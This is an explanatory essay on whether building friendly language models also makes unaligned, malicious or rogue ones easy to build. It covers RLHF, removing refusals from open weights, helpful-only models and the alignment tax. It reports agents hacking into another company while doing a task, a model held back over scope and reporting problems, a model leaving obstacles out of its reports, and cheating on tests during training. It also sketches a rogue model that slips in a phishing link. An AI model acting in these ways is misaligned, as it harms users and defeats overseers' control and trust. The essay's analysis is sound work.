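# Can alignment keep unaligned language models from being built? The argument that friendly models imply evil ones

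## What do friendly, unaligned and evil mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make such systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and chatbots behave well largely because of it. One argument holds that this work can't prevent badly behaved models, because whoever shows that a capable, friendly model can exist has also shown that a capable, evil one can. Whether the argument is right depends a good deal on what "evil" means, since people use the word for quite different kinds of model, and on where a model's good behaviour comes from.

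### How developers make a chat model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The numbers start out random. The developer then runs huge amounts of text through the model, much of it from the web. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the weights to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more likely. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a grasp of how swindlers and bigots write, because the text from the web includes their writing. The model produced by this stage is called a base model.

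A base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as an exam paper would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next fragment of a webpage and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar) points out that GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but that the opening words "Two Muslims walked into a" were enough to make it produce offensive stereotypes. It argues that this unreliability, more than any lack of ability, kept language models away from ordinary consumers.

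Instruction training comes next. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. After this, the model responds to a request by carrying it out.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and ranking answers is usually easier than composing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore starts by having the model produce several answers to the same prompt and a contractor rank them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

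These rankings then serve to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score, r. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a predicted chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the contractors' rankings as closely as possible.

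The last step is optimisation. The chat model answers a fresh batch of prompts (31,000 in the OpenAI experiment, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Because the reward model only approximates what people like, a chat model optimised hard against it tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good. The developer can then collect new ratings on the improved model and repeat the process.

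Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The architecture was identical, so the difference came from the human data. But this result is mostly about usefulness. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, and it did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias.

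Developers can use the same method to train refusals, by including harmful requests among the prompts and rewarding the answers that decline them. This safety training can now be quite fine-grained. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes training the model to decline a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

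Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Such a group is usually called the alignment target, meaning the person or group whose goals a model is trained to serve. The formula above works for any set of rankings, including one produced by fraudsters.

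Roughly speaking, GPT-3's ability came from text prediction and its manners from the later stages of training. That division has since become less accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a team of more than 30 people, gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. OpenAI's alignment work on Astra also extended to the choice of text for the first stage.

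A developer can add a safety classifier to the finished model. This second model checks requests, answers or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The chat model may decline a request, or the classifier may block it before the chat model starts to answer, and the user often can't tell which happened. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever outside customers have it operate other software, both to detect misbehaviour by the model itself and to learn more about it. Developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage, an approach they call defence in depth.

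### Who holds the weights

Instruction training, human feedback training and safety training all change the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets both the model's knowledge and its trained behavior. The classifier is a separate program on the developer's servers, so it stays with the developer, as do the monitoring, the usage logs and the power to close an account.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on those servers too. The user sends text through a website or an app and gets text back, and every request passes through whatever checks the developer has installed. Narayanan and colleagues note that a company with a centralised product can scan for known tricks and identify the users who try them. If a new trick appears, the company can retrain or withdraw the model for everybody at once.

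An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The effects of safety training are part of the weights, but the classifier is separate, and nobody has to run it. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, as the developer did, using their own examples to produce the behaviour they want. They can even train it to stop refusing requests. Narayanan and colleagues observe that even someone with a small budget can pay to have this done, and that people have already published models altered in this way.

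Once a model's weights are released, they also cannot be recalled. They spread across borders, and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed models at less than a year.

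The line between hosted and open-weight models is blurry. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model, which is presumably one reason OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the service, and Narayanan and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can undo its alignment too. The developer always holds the weights, and may keep a helpful-only model for internal use, one that follows instructions and has never learned to refuse harmful ones.

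### Three things people call evil

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a polite message reminding customers of an overdue bill. The model writes it. The user then asks the model to make the message appear to come from the customers' bank and to get them to type in a password.

A friendly model here means one that helps with ordinary work but refuses requests its developer considers harmful, so it writes the reminder and declines the change.

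A model that refuses nothing writes both messages. It would also write a leaflet warning the bank's customers about fraud if the next user asked for one. It complies with harmful requests because it lacks safeguards, not because it is malicious. Such a model is unaligned in the sense that it never had safety training or has lost it. Calling it unaligned implies nothing about its maker's motives, since a security team might want such a model to test a bank's spam filter. A base model is also unaligned, but it would be harder to use for fraud because it has not learned to follow instructions.

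Now suppose a fraud ring has trained a model on its own preferences and runs it behind a fake bank help page. This model writes both messages for the ring. When a worried customer asks whether the message is genuine, the model reassures her. It may refuse to tell her who runs the page, so a refusal alone doesn't show that a model is friendly. Yet this model is aligned by a standard definition of the word, because it advances the objectives that a particular group intended for it. The problem is entirely with the group. A model that refuses nothing would be less useful to the ring, since it might answer the customer's question truthfully. The ring's model is a malicious model, meaning one that someone built or altered in order to do harm.

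The last kind of model pursues harm without being asked. When a shopkeeper requests only the reminder, the model adds a link to a page that collects passwords. It might still decline a request for the fraudulent version, because a model that openly helps with fraud is likely to lose its access to customers. It could therefore look exactly like the friendly model if judged only by which requests it accepts. Much writing on the subject calls this kind of model "rogue AI", and preventing it is a central aim of alignment research.

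The best-known incident of 2026 falls somewhat short of that picture. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (models that act through other software instead of only answering) hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack the company, but they did it while carrying out a task that people had set. Overstepping in pursuit of a task is different from having damage as the goal.

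How much the rogue case should count is disputed. Narayanan and colleagues argue that well-resourced people will do harm with AI well before any rogue system does, that alignment offers no protection against those people, and that its power to stop a rogue system is therefore moot. The first two steps are plausible, but the conclusion also requires that defences against human attackers be good enough against a developer's own model misbehaving inside the developer's own systems. That isn't obvious, and OpenAI does not act as if it believed it. Its *Safety overview* calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by its models, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

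The three kinds of evil can overlap, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model shows that it is easy to get a model that refuses nothing. Making that model serve a fraud ring reliably takes further work, and whether it would ever pursue harm unprompted is a separate question.

A model can be more or less friendly. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done, according to a statement from the company's head of safety systems in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the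 blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that this model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports.

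## What does the argument that friendly models imply evil ones claim?

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, states the argument most directly in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). (Artificial superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task.) He imagines that people work out how to build AI systems that everyone agrees are perfectly aligned, and concludes that this "will inevitably result in non-aligned systems". AI systems consist mostly of ideas, he argues, so other people will use the ideas behind the safe system to build less safe ones, some through incompetence and some because they mean something different by "safe". If he knew how to build such a system, he writes, then Vladimir Putin must be able to build one too, probably with very different guardrails. High capital costs and scarce material make it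 feasible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas AI gets cheaper as ideas improve and the price of computing falls. GPT-3 took a large team and a lot of money, but by 2023 small open-source groups were getting better results on modest budgets.

Very little of this depends on superintelligence, so it carries over to language models. The argument has four premises:

1. A model's abilities are separable from its goals, so a model as capable as the friendly one could have bad goals, or none.
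2. Whoever can make a friendly model of a given capability can make an equally capable one without the friendliness at little extra cost.
3. The means of doing so (weights, methods, data, computing power) spread beyond careful developers.
4. Somebody who has the means wants the unaligned model, and nobody stops them.

The conclusion is that an unaligned model as capable as the friendly one will exist.

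Nielsen argues mainly for the last two premises. He supports premise 2 with an analogy to a soup that needs 123 ingredients in exact proportions and turns poisonous if the cook gets one wrong. The analogy makes it plausible that people will build unsafe systems by accident. But premise 2 also requires the unaligned model to be just as good, and the analogy is less convincing about capability, because a team careless enough to get a model's safety wrong will probably get other things wrong too. Premise 2 doesn't depend on the stronger "AI alignment paradox", the claim that teaching a model good behaviour makes bad behaviour easier to produce.

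Premise 2 implies premise 1, since anything that can be built cheaply is possible. Premise 1 is still worth discussing separately because it has a well-known philosophical defence, which people sometimes use as if it established the rest of the argument.

### The orthogonality thesis

The defence is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

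Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. His first reply draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, an agent could learn every moral fact and keep counting sand. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom allows exceptions in a few extreme cases. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

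In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. He asks readers to suppose that aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would yield, then look for plans that yield more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions. The weak form is that such an agent exists among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or complicated, beyond the difficulty of making paperclips.

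Both forms of the thesis concern which designs are possible. Yudkowsky says the thesis leaves open whether any researcher would want to build the paperclip maker, and he uses it just as much to support the claim that a nice AI is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to produce, even for people who know how to build the intelligence.

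The gap between the thesis and premise 2 is easiest to see with the two side by side:

- Orthogonality thesis: for every goal, there is some possible agent of high intelligence that pursues it.
- Premise 2: for this friendly model, there is a cheap route to an equally capable model without its friendliness.

The thesis can be true even if premise 2 is false. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum discussion of a post by the writer Beren, describes how. Some reinforcement learning systems learn directly which actions earn reward, rather than storing their goal in a separate component that an engineer could swap out. This is efficient because they don't have to search through possible plans each time they act, and they can ignore features of the world that are irrelevant to their reward. But behaviour that was excellent under one reward may be very poor under another. An equally able system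 with a different goal is still possible, but its maker might have to repeat much of the training. How closely chat models resemble such systems is an empirical question that arguments about possible minds can't settle.

Armstrong (2013), in *General purpose intelligence*, comes somewhat closer to premise 2 by arguing that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. This claim is about what real builders could do, but it doesn't address how much money or effort that would take.

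The claim that hostile AI is likely goes further still. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then talking as if they had shown that it is likely, or even that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice. The post reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that the two have little or no relationship. This is weak evidence because the wording was ambiguous, and 10 of 13 respondents to a reworded version chose options about theoretical possibility. The post's central point doesn't depend on the poll, though. It lists several reasons why capable AI might usually turn out friendly, the most important being that the vast majority of developers want it to be. That is a good reason to expect most models to be friendly, but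 a much weaker objection to premise 4, which needs only one exception.

The thesis is hardly needed for the mildest kind of evil model, one that refuses nothing, because such a model doesn't need an evil final goal, or any final goal. The thesis matters much more for the rogue kind.

### Four things "implies" can mean

People who say that a friendly model implies an evil one may mean only that the evil one *could exist*. The friendly model proves that people can reach its level of capability, and premise 1 extends this to models with other goals. This claim is hard to deny, but not much follows from it, since lots of terrible things could exist.

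They may mean that the evil model *would cost little more*. This is premise 2, which also requires that the model lose little ability in the process. If removing a model's friendliness costs almost nothing in computing power but makes the model much worse at planning a fraud, the premise is false for that model.

More often they mean that the evil model *will exist*. This takes the cost claim together with premises 3 and 4, although there is some give between them. The extra cost need not be small if a government wants the model badly enough to pay a great deal. Nor do the means have to spread if the careful developer itself wants an unaligned model. A company's internal helpful-only model is enough to make "will exist" true in a very mild sense. For a malicious model, by contrast, a lot depends on how many people get hold of the means. Suppose that N groups have them, and that each has the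 same independent chance q of building the model. The chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at half a percent, the chance is about 5% with ten groups and over 99% with a thousand. So the conclusion can be close to certain even if nearly everyone is decent, once enough people have the means. But assuming that the groups are independent makes the argument look stronger than it is. A shortage of chips or an effective ban would hold back many groups at once, and adding more similar groups would then barely raise the chance.

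Finally, they may mean that the evil model *will do comparable harm*. The four premises don't establish this without a further one, that the people who run the unaligned model will have enough chips, money and access to victims to do as much damage as its abilities allow, and that defences (including the friendly models) won't stop most of it. Nielsen points out that a given capability gets cheaper over time, but by the time a criminal group can afford today's best model, the careful developers will probably have a better one. Cheap computing is therefore better evidence that evil models will exist than that they will do comparable harm. Nielsen would probably answer with the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that some cheap technology could devastate humanity. If that is true, the careful developers' head start might offer little protection.

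### Would someone have built the evil model anyway?

"Implies" also suggests that the friendly model is to blame for bringing about the evil one. But if someone would have built the unaligned model even if nobody had built the friendly one, the friendly model did not enable it.

Base models are the simplest case, because the unaligned model would still exist if the developer had skipped the later stages of training. A government with its own AI programme is a similar case if it would have gone ahead regardless.

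Suppose a fraud ring downloads an open-weight chat model and trains away its refusals. Whether the friendly model made this possible depends on what we compare it with. If the developer had never trained a model, or had kept the weights private, the ring would have had nothing to start from (assuming there was no substitute). But if the developer had published the same model without safety training, the ring would have got what it wanted sooner and with less work. So the model's capability and publication enabled the ring, and the refusals, if anything, slowed it down a little. I think much of the argument's rhetorical force comes from comparing a capable model with no model, but the conclusion people draw is about alignment, which requires comparing a capable model with safety training to the same model without it.

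Instruction training makes a model more pleasant to use and more useful to a fraudster. Whether friendliness helped the fraud ring therefore depends on whether "friendliness" includes that training or only the model's refusals.

The test has limits too. If two companies publish similar models, the ring can replace either with the other, so each company passes the test even though together they supplied the ring. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, which misses changes in timing. A friendly model might lead to an unaligned one several years earlier without being necessary for it, and Nielsen thinks that alignment work speeds up the whole field by making AI attractive to customers and investors. Passing the test also doesn't make anyone safer, because a government's malicious model is just as dangerous if the government would have built it anyway.

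### The case against controllable AI

*Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment*, a 2022 essay first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument. It starts by accepting the usual case for alignment research. People will one day be able to design AI that is very good at achieving its goals. Those goals might differ from the designers' own, so AI that is out of control could cause very bad futures, and alignment research makes this less likely or less severe. But the essay adds that bad people could also use powerful, controllable AI to bring about very bad futures, or to lock in their values for an extremely long time. Because alignment research makes AI easier to control, it reduces the risk from uncontrolled AI but increases the risk from bad people with controlled AI.

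This argument is narrower than the one with four premises. It covers only malicious models that serve bad people faithfully, so a model that merely lacks refusals doesn't count. It also claims only that research makes such models easier to build, not that someone will inevitably build them. It therefore already compares a world with the research to a world without it, as the counterfactual test requires. Its weakness is that the essay gives no evidence of how much the research helps bad people, and it leaves readers to judge how likely the two kinds of future are.

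One reader doubted that there was a problem, arguing that extinction is quite bad and that some of the civilisations today's "bad actors" would create might well be better. The author replied that the strength of the argument depends on a person's other beliefs, and that futures shaped by uncontrolled AI seemed unlikely.

The essay proposes a remedy: research on AI that reasons about morality for itself and doesn't simply do what its designer wants. An obvious worry is that bad people would pick out the independent AIs that happened to share their aims. The author replies that bad people would probably prefer obedient AI. That seems right, but it means the remedy can do little, because obedient AI remains available to them. At best, a researcher who switches to this research stops adding to what bad people can use.

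### Are guardrails unstable?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a more developed reason to believe premise 2 than he gave in his first notes two years earlier. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI for help with a pandemic virus. The usual response is that developers will align their systems to refuse. Nielsen replies that somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and that people will disagree about which ones are. He doubts that national militaries, many open-source groups or idealists about knowledge will accept the limits placed on today's consumer chatbots, and he quotes Elon Musk's call for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe. He adds that developers can easily use the techniques behind safe models to make less safe ones. His example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose system appeared to him to have few or no safeguards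 against biological misuse. Even without such developers, he thinks, guardrails are probably easy to remove. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

These examples rest on an asymmetry between two goals. Nielsen considers understanding reality as deeply as possible a simple goal with a clear target, whereas alignment adds complicated guardrails that people disagree about and keep changing their minds about. He concludes that unrestricted systems are inherently far easier to build than aligned ones, and that this makes alignment unstable. Bostrom made a similar point in 2012, writing that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. If that is right, a developer who has built a friendly model should find an unfriendly one easier to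 build.

This asymmetry holds almost by definition for a model that refuses nothing, since its builder skips a step. But such a model is not reliably truthful, because a base model reproduces the errors and lies in its training text along with the truths. Making it useful requires people to judge what counts as a good answer, and those judgements are as open to dispute as judgements about which answers are dangerous. The asymmetry fits malicious models even less well. A fraud ring also has to align its model, and there's no obvious reason why serving the ring should be a simpler goal than serving a chatbot company.

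The inference from disagreement to instability is also hasty. People can dispute where a boundary lies and still agree about what is far beyond it. An army that rejects a company's rules on weapons still doesn't want its own model to help a doomsday cult. So disagreement should mostly produce models with different guardrails, and only sometimes models with none. DeepSeek released a capable model with few guardrails, and one such developer may be enough to satisfy premise 4. But a dispute about dangerous truths may not have been the cause, since a developer might also skip safeguards to save money or time.

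Readers who replied to Nielsen mostly argued about parts of the essay other than the asymmetry. Under the LessWrong copy of *ASI existential risk*, one reader suggested aligning an ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader noted that people have often foreseen such dangers early, and that physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction well before anyone discovered fission. Such a principle might stop a well-designed system from uncovering dangerous knowledge on its own initiative, but it wouldn't constrain a system that someone else builds without it, which is the kind Nielsen is worried about.

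A different reply on LessWrong challenges premise 3 more strongly. It argues that the bottleneck to human-level AI has turned out to be huge amounts of computing power, which requires corporate funding and which states can easily restrict. This is compatible with Nielsen's claim that costs collapse, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability can fall quickly while the price of reaching the highest level stays enormous. In that case, unaligned models would keep appearing but would lag behind the best friendly ones.

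Others disputed the assumption that nobody will stop the builders. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *ASI existential risk* argued that other defences only delay the danger, whereas a truly aligned ASI could provide a stable long-term solution. A critic on LessWrong answered that an ASI with that much power would have to dissolve existing human institutions, which would resist. Another Effective Altruism Forum reply held that no plausible technology outside biotechnology, and perhaps nanotechnology, could ruin humanity. Even if true, this does little to weaken the argument, because Nielsen's own example is a virus.

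## Does every friendly model have an equally capable unaligned counterpart?

For most chat models, an unaligned model existed first, because developers train the base model before they teach it to behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests, describes this order. The models were first pretrained to predict text. They then had further training meant to produce an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. So at some point Anthropic presumably had a model with most of Fable's knowledge and much less of its good behaviour.

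Machine learning doesn't require developers to make a model capable before aligning it. In early experiments with human feedback, simulated robots learned from people's ratings how to move, so there was never a skilled but unaligned robot. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) attributes the usual order for language models to history. Early models could do so little that making them more powerful seemed the urgent problem. By the time many people worried about the models' values, developers already had a working training procedure, and the easy fix was to add a step at the end.

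A base model is less capable than the chat model made from it at the work people now want from these systems, so the base model alone doesn't show that every friendly model has an equally capable unaligned counterpart.

### Why a base model makes a poor agent

An agent works through a task in many steps, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. A base model only continues text, so when asked to fix a program, it may write a complaint from another programmer with the same problem. People can get better results by writing the prompt so that the most likely continuation is a good answer. But Aydin and colleagues describe a base model as a "mixture of personas", able to imitate any of the writers in its training text given the right context. The context keeps changing over a long task, so the model may start imitating a different writer.

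Small lapses matter more as tasks get longer. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore differ greatly in how often they finish long tasks.

Developers train much of this reliability in after pretraining, increasingly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. For example, the model tries to repair a program, the computer runs the program's tests, and training makes the steps that led to a pass more likely. Nobody has to rate whether the model was polite or the program was a good thing to build. This training makes a model more capable without making it friendlier, and can make it behave worse, since cheating sometimes passes the tests. Anthropic's card has a section on cheating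 and lying in these exercises.

Researchers disagree about how much ability comes from this later training. Aydin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model absorbs the "overwhelming majority" of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains in capability increasingly come from later techniques. These claims are compatible, since pretraining could still account for most of the total even if later techniques account for more of the recent gains. But if the report is right, base models are becoming worse substitutes for finished models. Someone who obtained a 2026 base model would have its knowledge but would still have to supply a growing share of the training that makes it useful.

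### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is a much closer counterpart, because it has the later training that makes a model useful, without the refusals. Developers make such models on purpose, because they can't tell from a model that declines to discuss weapons how much help it would give if somebody got past the refusals.

Anthropic says that the versions of its model that exist during training include a "helpful-only" one, "which does not include any safeguards", and that outside testers may get the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Several of its tests on chemical and biological weapons were prone to what the card calls "refusal-based underperformance", so the company took those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety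 training" that ran simulated covert influence campaigns. The variant did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

The company also uses helpful-only models to check its other models. In the automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour, two AI investigators, one of which was a helpful-only variant, probed the model in thousands of conversations. An investigator that refused unpleasant scenarios would presumably be less useful. So a careful developer can have good reasons to want an unaligned model.

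Experts in biological defence rated how much the helpful-only snapshot would help someone develop a weapon, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Their median score was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The scores are rough because there were few raters and they disagreed widely, but they indicate that the snapshot is capable and has lost most of its refusals.

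It is harder to say whether the helpful-only model was *equally* capable. According to Anthropic, it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Testers also found that the model gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them and offered figures that turned out to be guesses. The finished Mythos 5.1 had some of the same faults, but Anthropic says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant.

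That last remark matters for the premise because it hints that removing safety training can also weaken a model's judgement. One possible reason is that the same stage of training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to admit when it doesn't know something, so a developer who skips part of it loses some of both. Another is that the testers had an earlier snapshot with less training. The card doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the difference looks modest, and a weapons programme with its own experts could correct some of the errors. An amateur would be less able to do so. The testers observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while the others carried them forward.

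### Are Fable and Mythos such a pair?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and the system card says they share "identical model weights". Anyone can buy access to Fable, while Mythos is available only to vetted people and organisations working on computer security or the life sciences. Anthropic started this arrangement in June 2026, when its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Mythos as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". It kept the arrangement for the current pair, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

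This sounds like a friendly model with an evil twin, sold by the same company. But the safeguards in question are mostly safety classifiers outside the model. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers it. For the 5.2 pair, that means Opus 4.8 for computer security and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Since the weights are identical, Mythos has had exactly the same safety training as Fable. In tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. (One passage of the card says that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", which makes sense only if it means the extra ones around the model.)

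By Anthropic's own measure, the version with fewer safeguards was slightly more aligned. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes the card's finding that Fable with its classifiers switched on "measures slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone". The older model that takes over after a block answers some requests that Mythos would have refused. The system that customers use combines several programs, so it can be more or less aligned than its main model.

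Fable and Mythos therefore show that one set of weights can serve customers with different permissions, but not that a friendly model has an equally capable unaligned counterpart. Showing that would require comparing either of them with the helpful-only version, which Anthropic does not release.

### What does alignment add or take away?

Researchers use the term alignment tax for the performance, money or time that a developer gives up by aligning a model. For performance on some test, a simple way to express it is

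T = (U − A) / U

where U is the unaligned model's score and A is the aligned model's. If T is positive, the unaligned model is better. If T is zero, the two are equal. The premise of equal capability fails only if T is clearly negative, which would mean that alignment makes a model more capable and that leaving it out costs something. So people who hope that friendliness will hold back unaligned models need more than a low alignment tax. They need a negative one, and it has to survive when a rival copies everything except the refusals.

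InstructGPT provides little evidence about what training a model to refuse requests adds to its capability. In 2022, contractors preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. By that measure, a developer who left out the human data would have needed a far larger model to keep up. But the contractors were judging how well an answer did what the prompt asked, and a helpful-only model is also trained to do that.

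The same experiment also found a tax in the ordinary sense, since training on human feedback made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training. Whether the training helps or hurts can thus depend on the test, and a developer can reduce the loss with some care.

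In 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 hard tasks that a model works through using a computer's command line. The tasks include physics simulations, formal proofs and making programs run faster on graphics chips. Mythos ran ten times on each task and scored 60.9%, while Fable ran fifteen times on each and scored 55.8%, so T is about 8%. The standard error of each score was between 1.6 and 2 points. If the errors are independent, the gap of 5.1 points is roughly twice its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but cannot be ruled out. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 42% and 45%.

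Safety training can't have caused any of this gap, because both models have had the same amount. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. None of the task categories is about computer security, so the interventions look like false alarms. On two other tests in the card, Fable received a score of zero whenever its safeguards intervened. The benchmark measured how much a cautious filter lowered Fable's score, and that effect can shrink without any change to the weights. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

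The distinction is easy to miss from outside. paddo recounts that after Fable 5 returned to the market in July, many users were sure it had become stupider. A third party reran its benchmark and found that the weights hadn't changed, but a classifier was quietly sending the hardest tasks to an older model. The drop in performance came from the filter, not from what the model had learned, so anyone who holds the weights can avoid it by leaving the filter off.

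To measure how much safety training reduces reasoning ability, a developer would have to take two copies of a model from the same point in training, teach only one of them to refuse, and test both on harmless problems in mathematics, science and programming. Dangerous tasks can't be used for this comparison because a model that refuses scores zero even if it could have answered correctly, which is why Anthropic used the helpful-only snapshot. The developer also wants safety training to lower scores on those tasks, even to zero.

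Some indirect evidence suggests that safety training only slightly reduces a model's performance on ordinary work. According to its card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive subjects, and Anthropic reports that the Fable and Mythos models set new records on several outside benchmarks after all their safety training. A safety-trained model can evidently be among the most capable. But the competing models in those comparisons come from companies that also train refusals, so the records don't measure how well the same models would have done without safety training.

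The premise is roughly right for the helpful-only model and wrong for the base model. Alignment in the broad sense makes a model more useful mostly by teaching it to carry out instructions and finish long tasks, and a developer can keep all of that while leaving out the refusals. The main hint that a helpful-only model may be less capable is the possible loss of judgement that Anthropic noticed in its own variant, but the loss would have to be much larger to make the unaligned model safe to ignore.

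### Can a developer avoid the unaligned stage?

If the problem is that safety training comes last, developers could teach values from the start, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-6 Astra. If that worked completely, there would be no capable, unaligned base model for the developer to keep, a thief to steal, or later retraining to restore.

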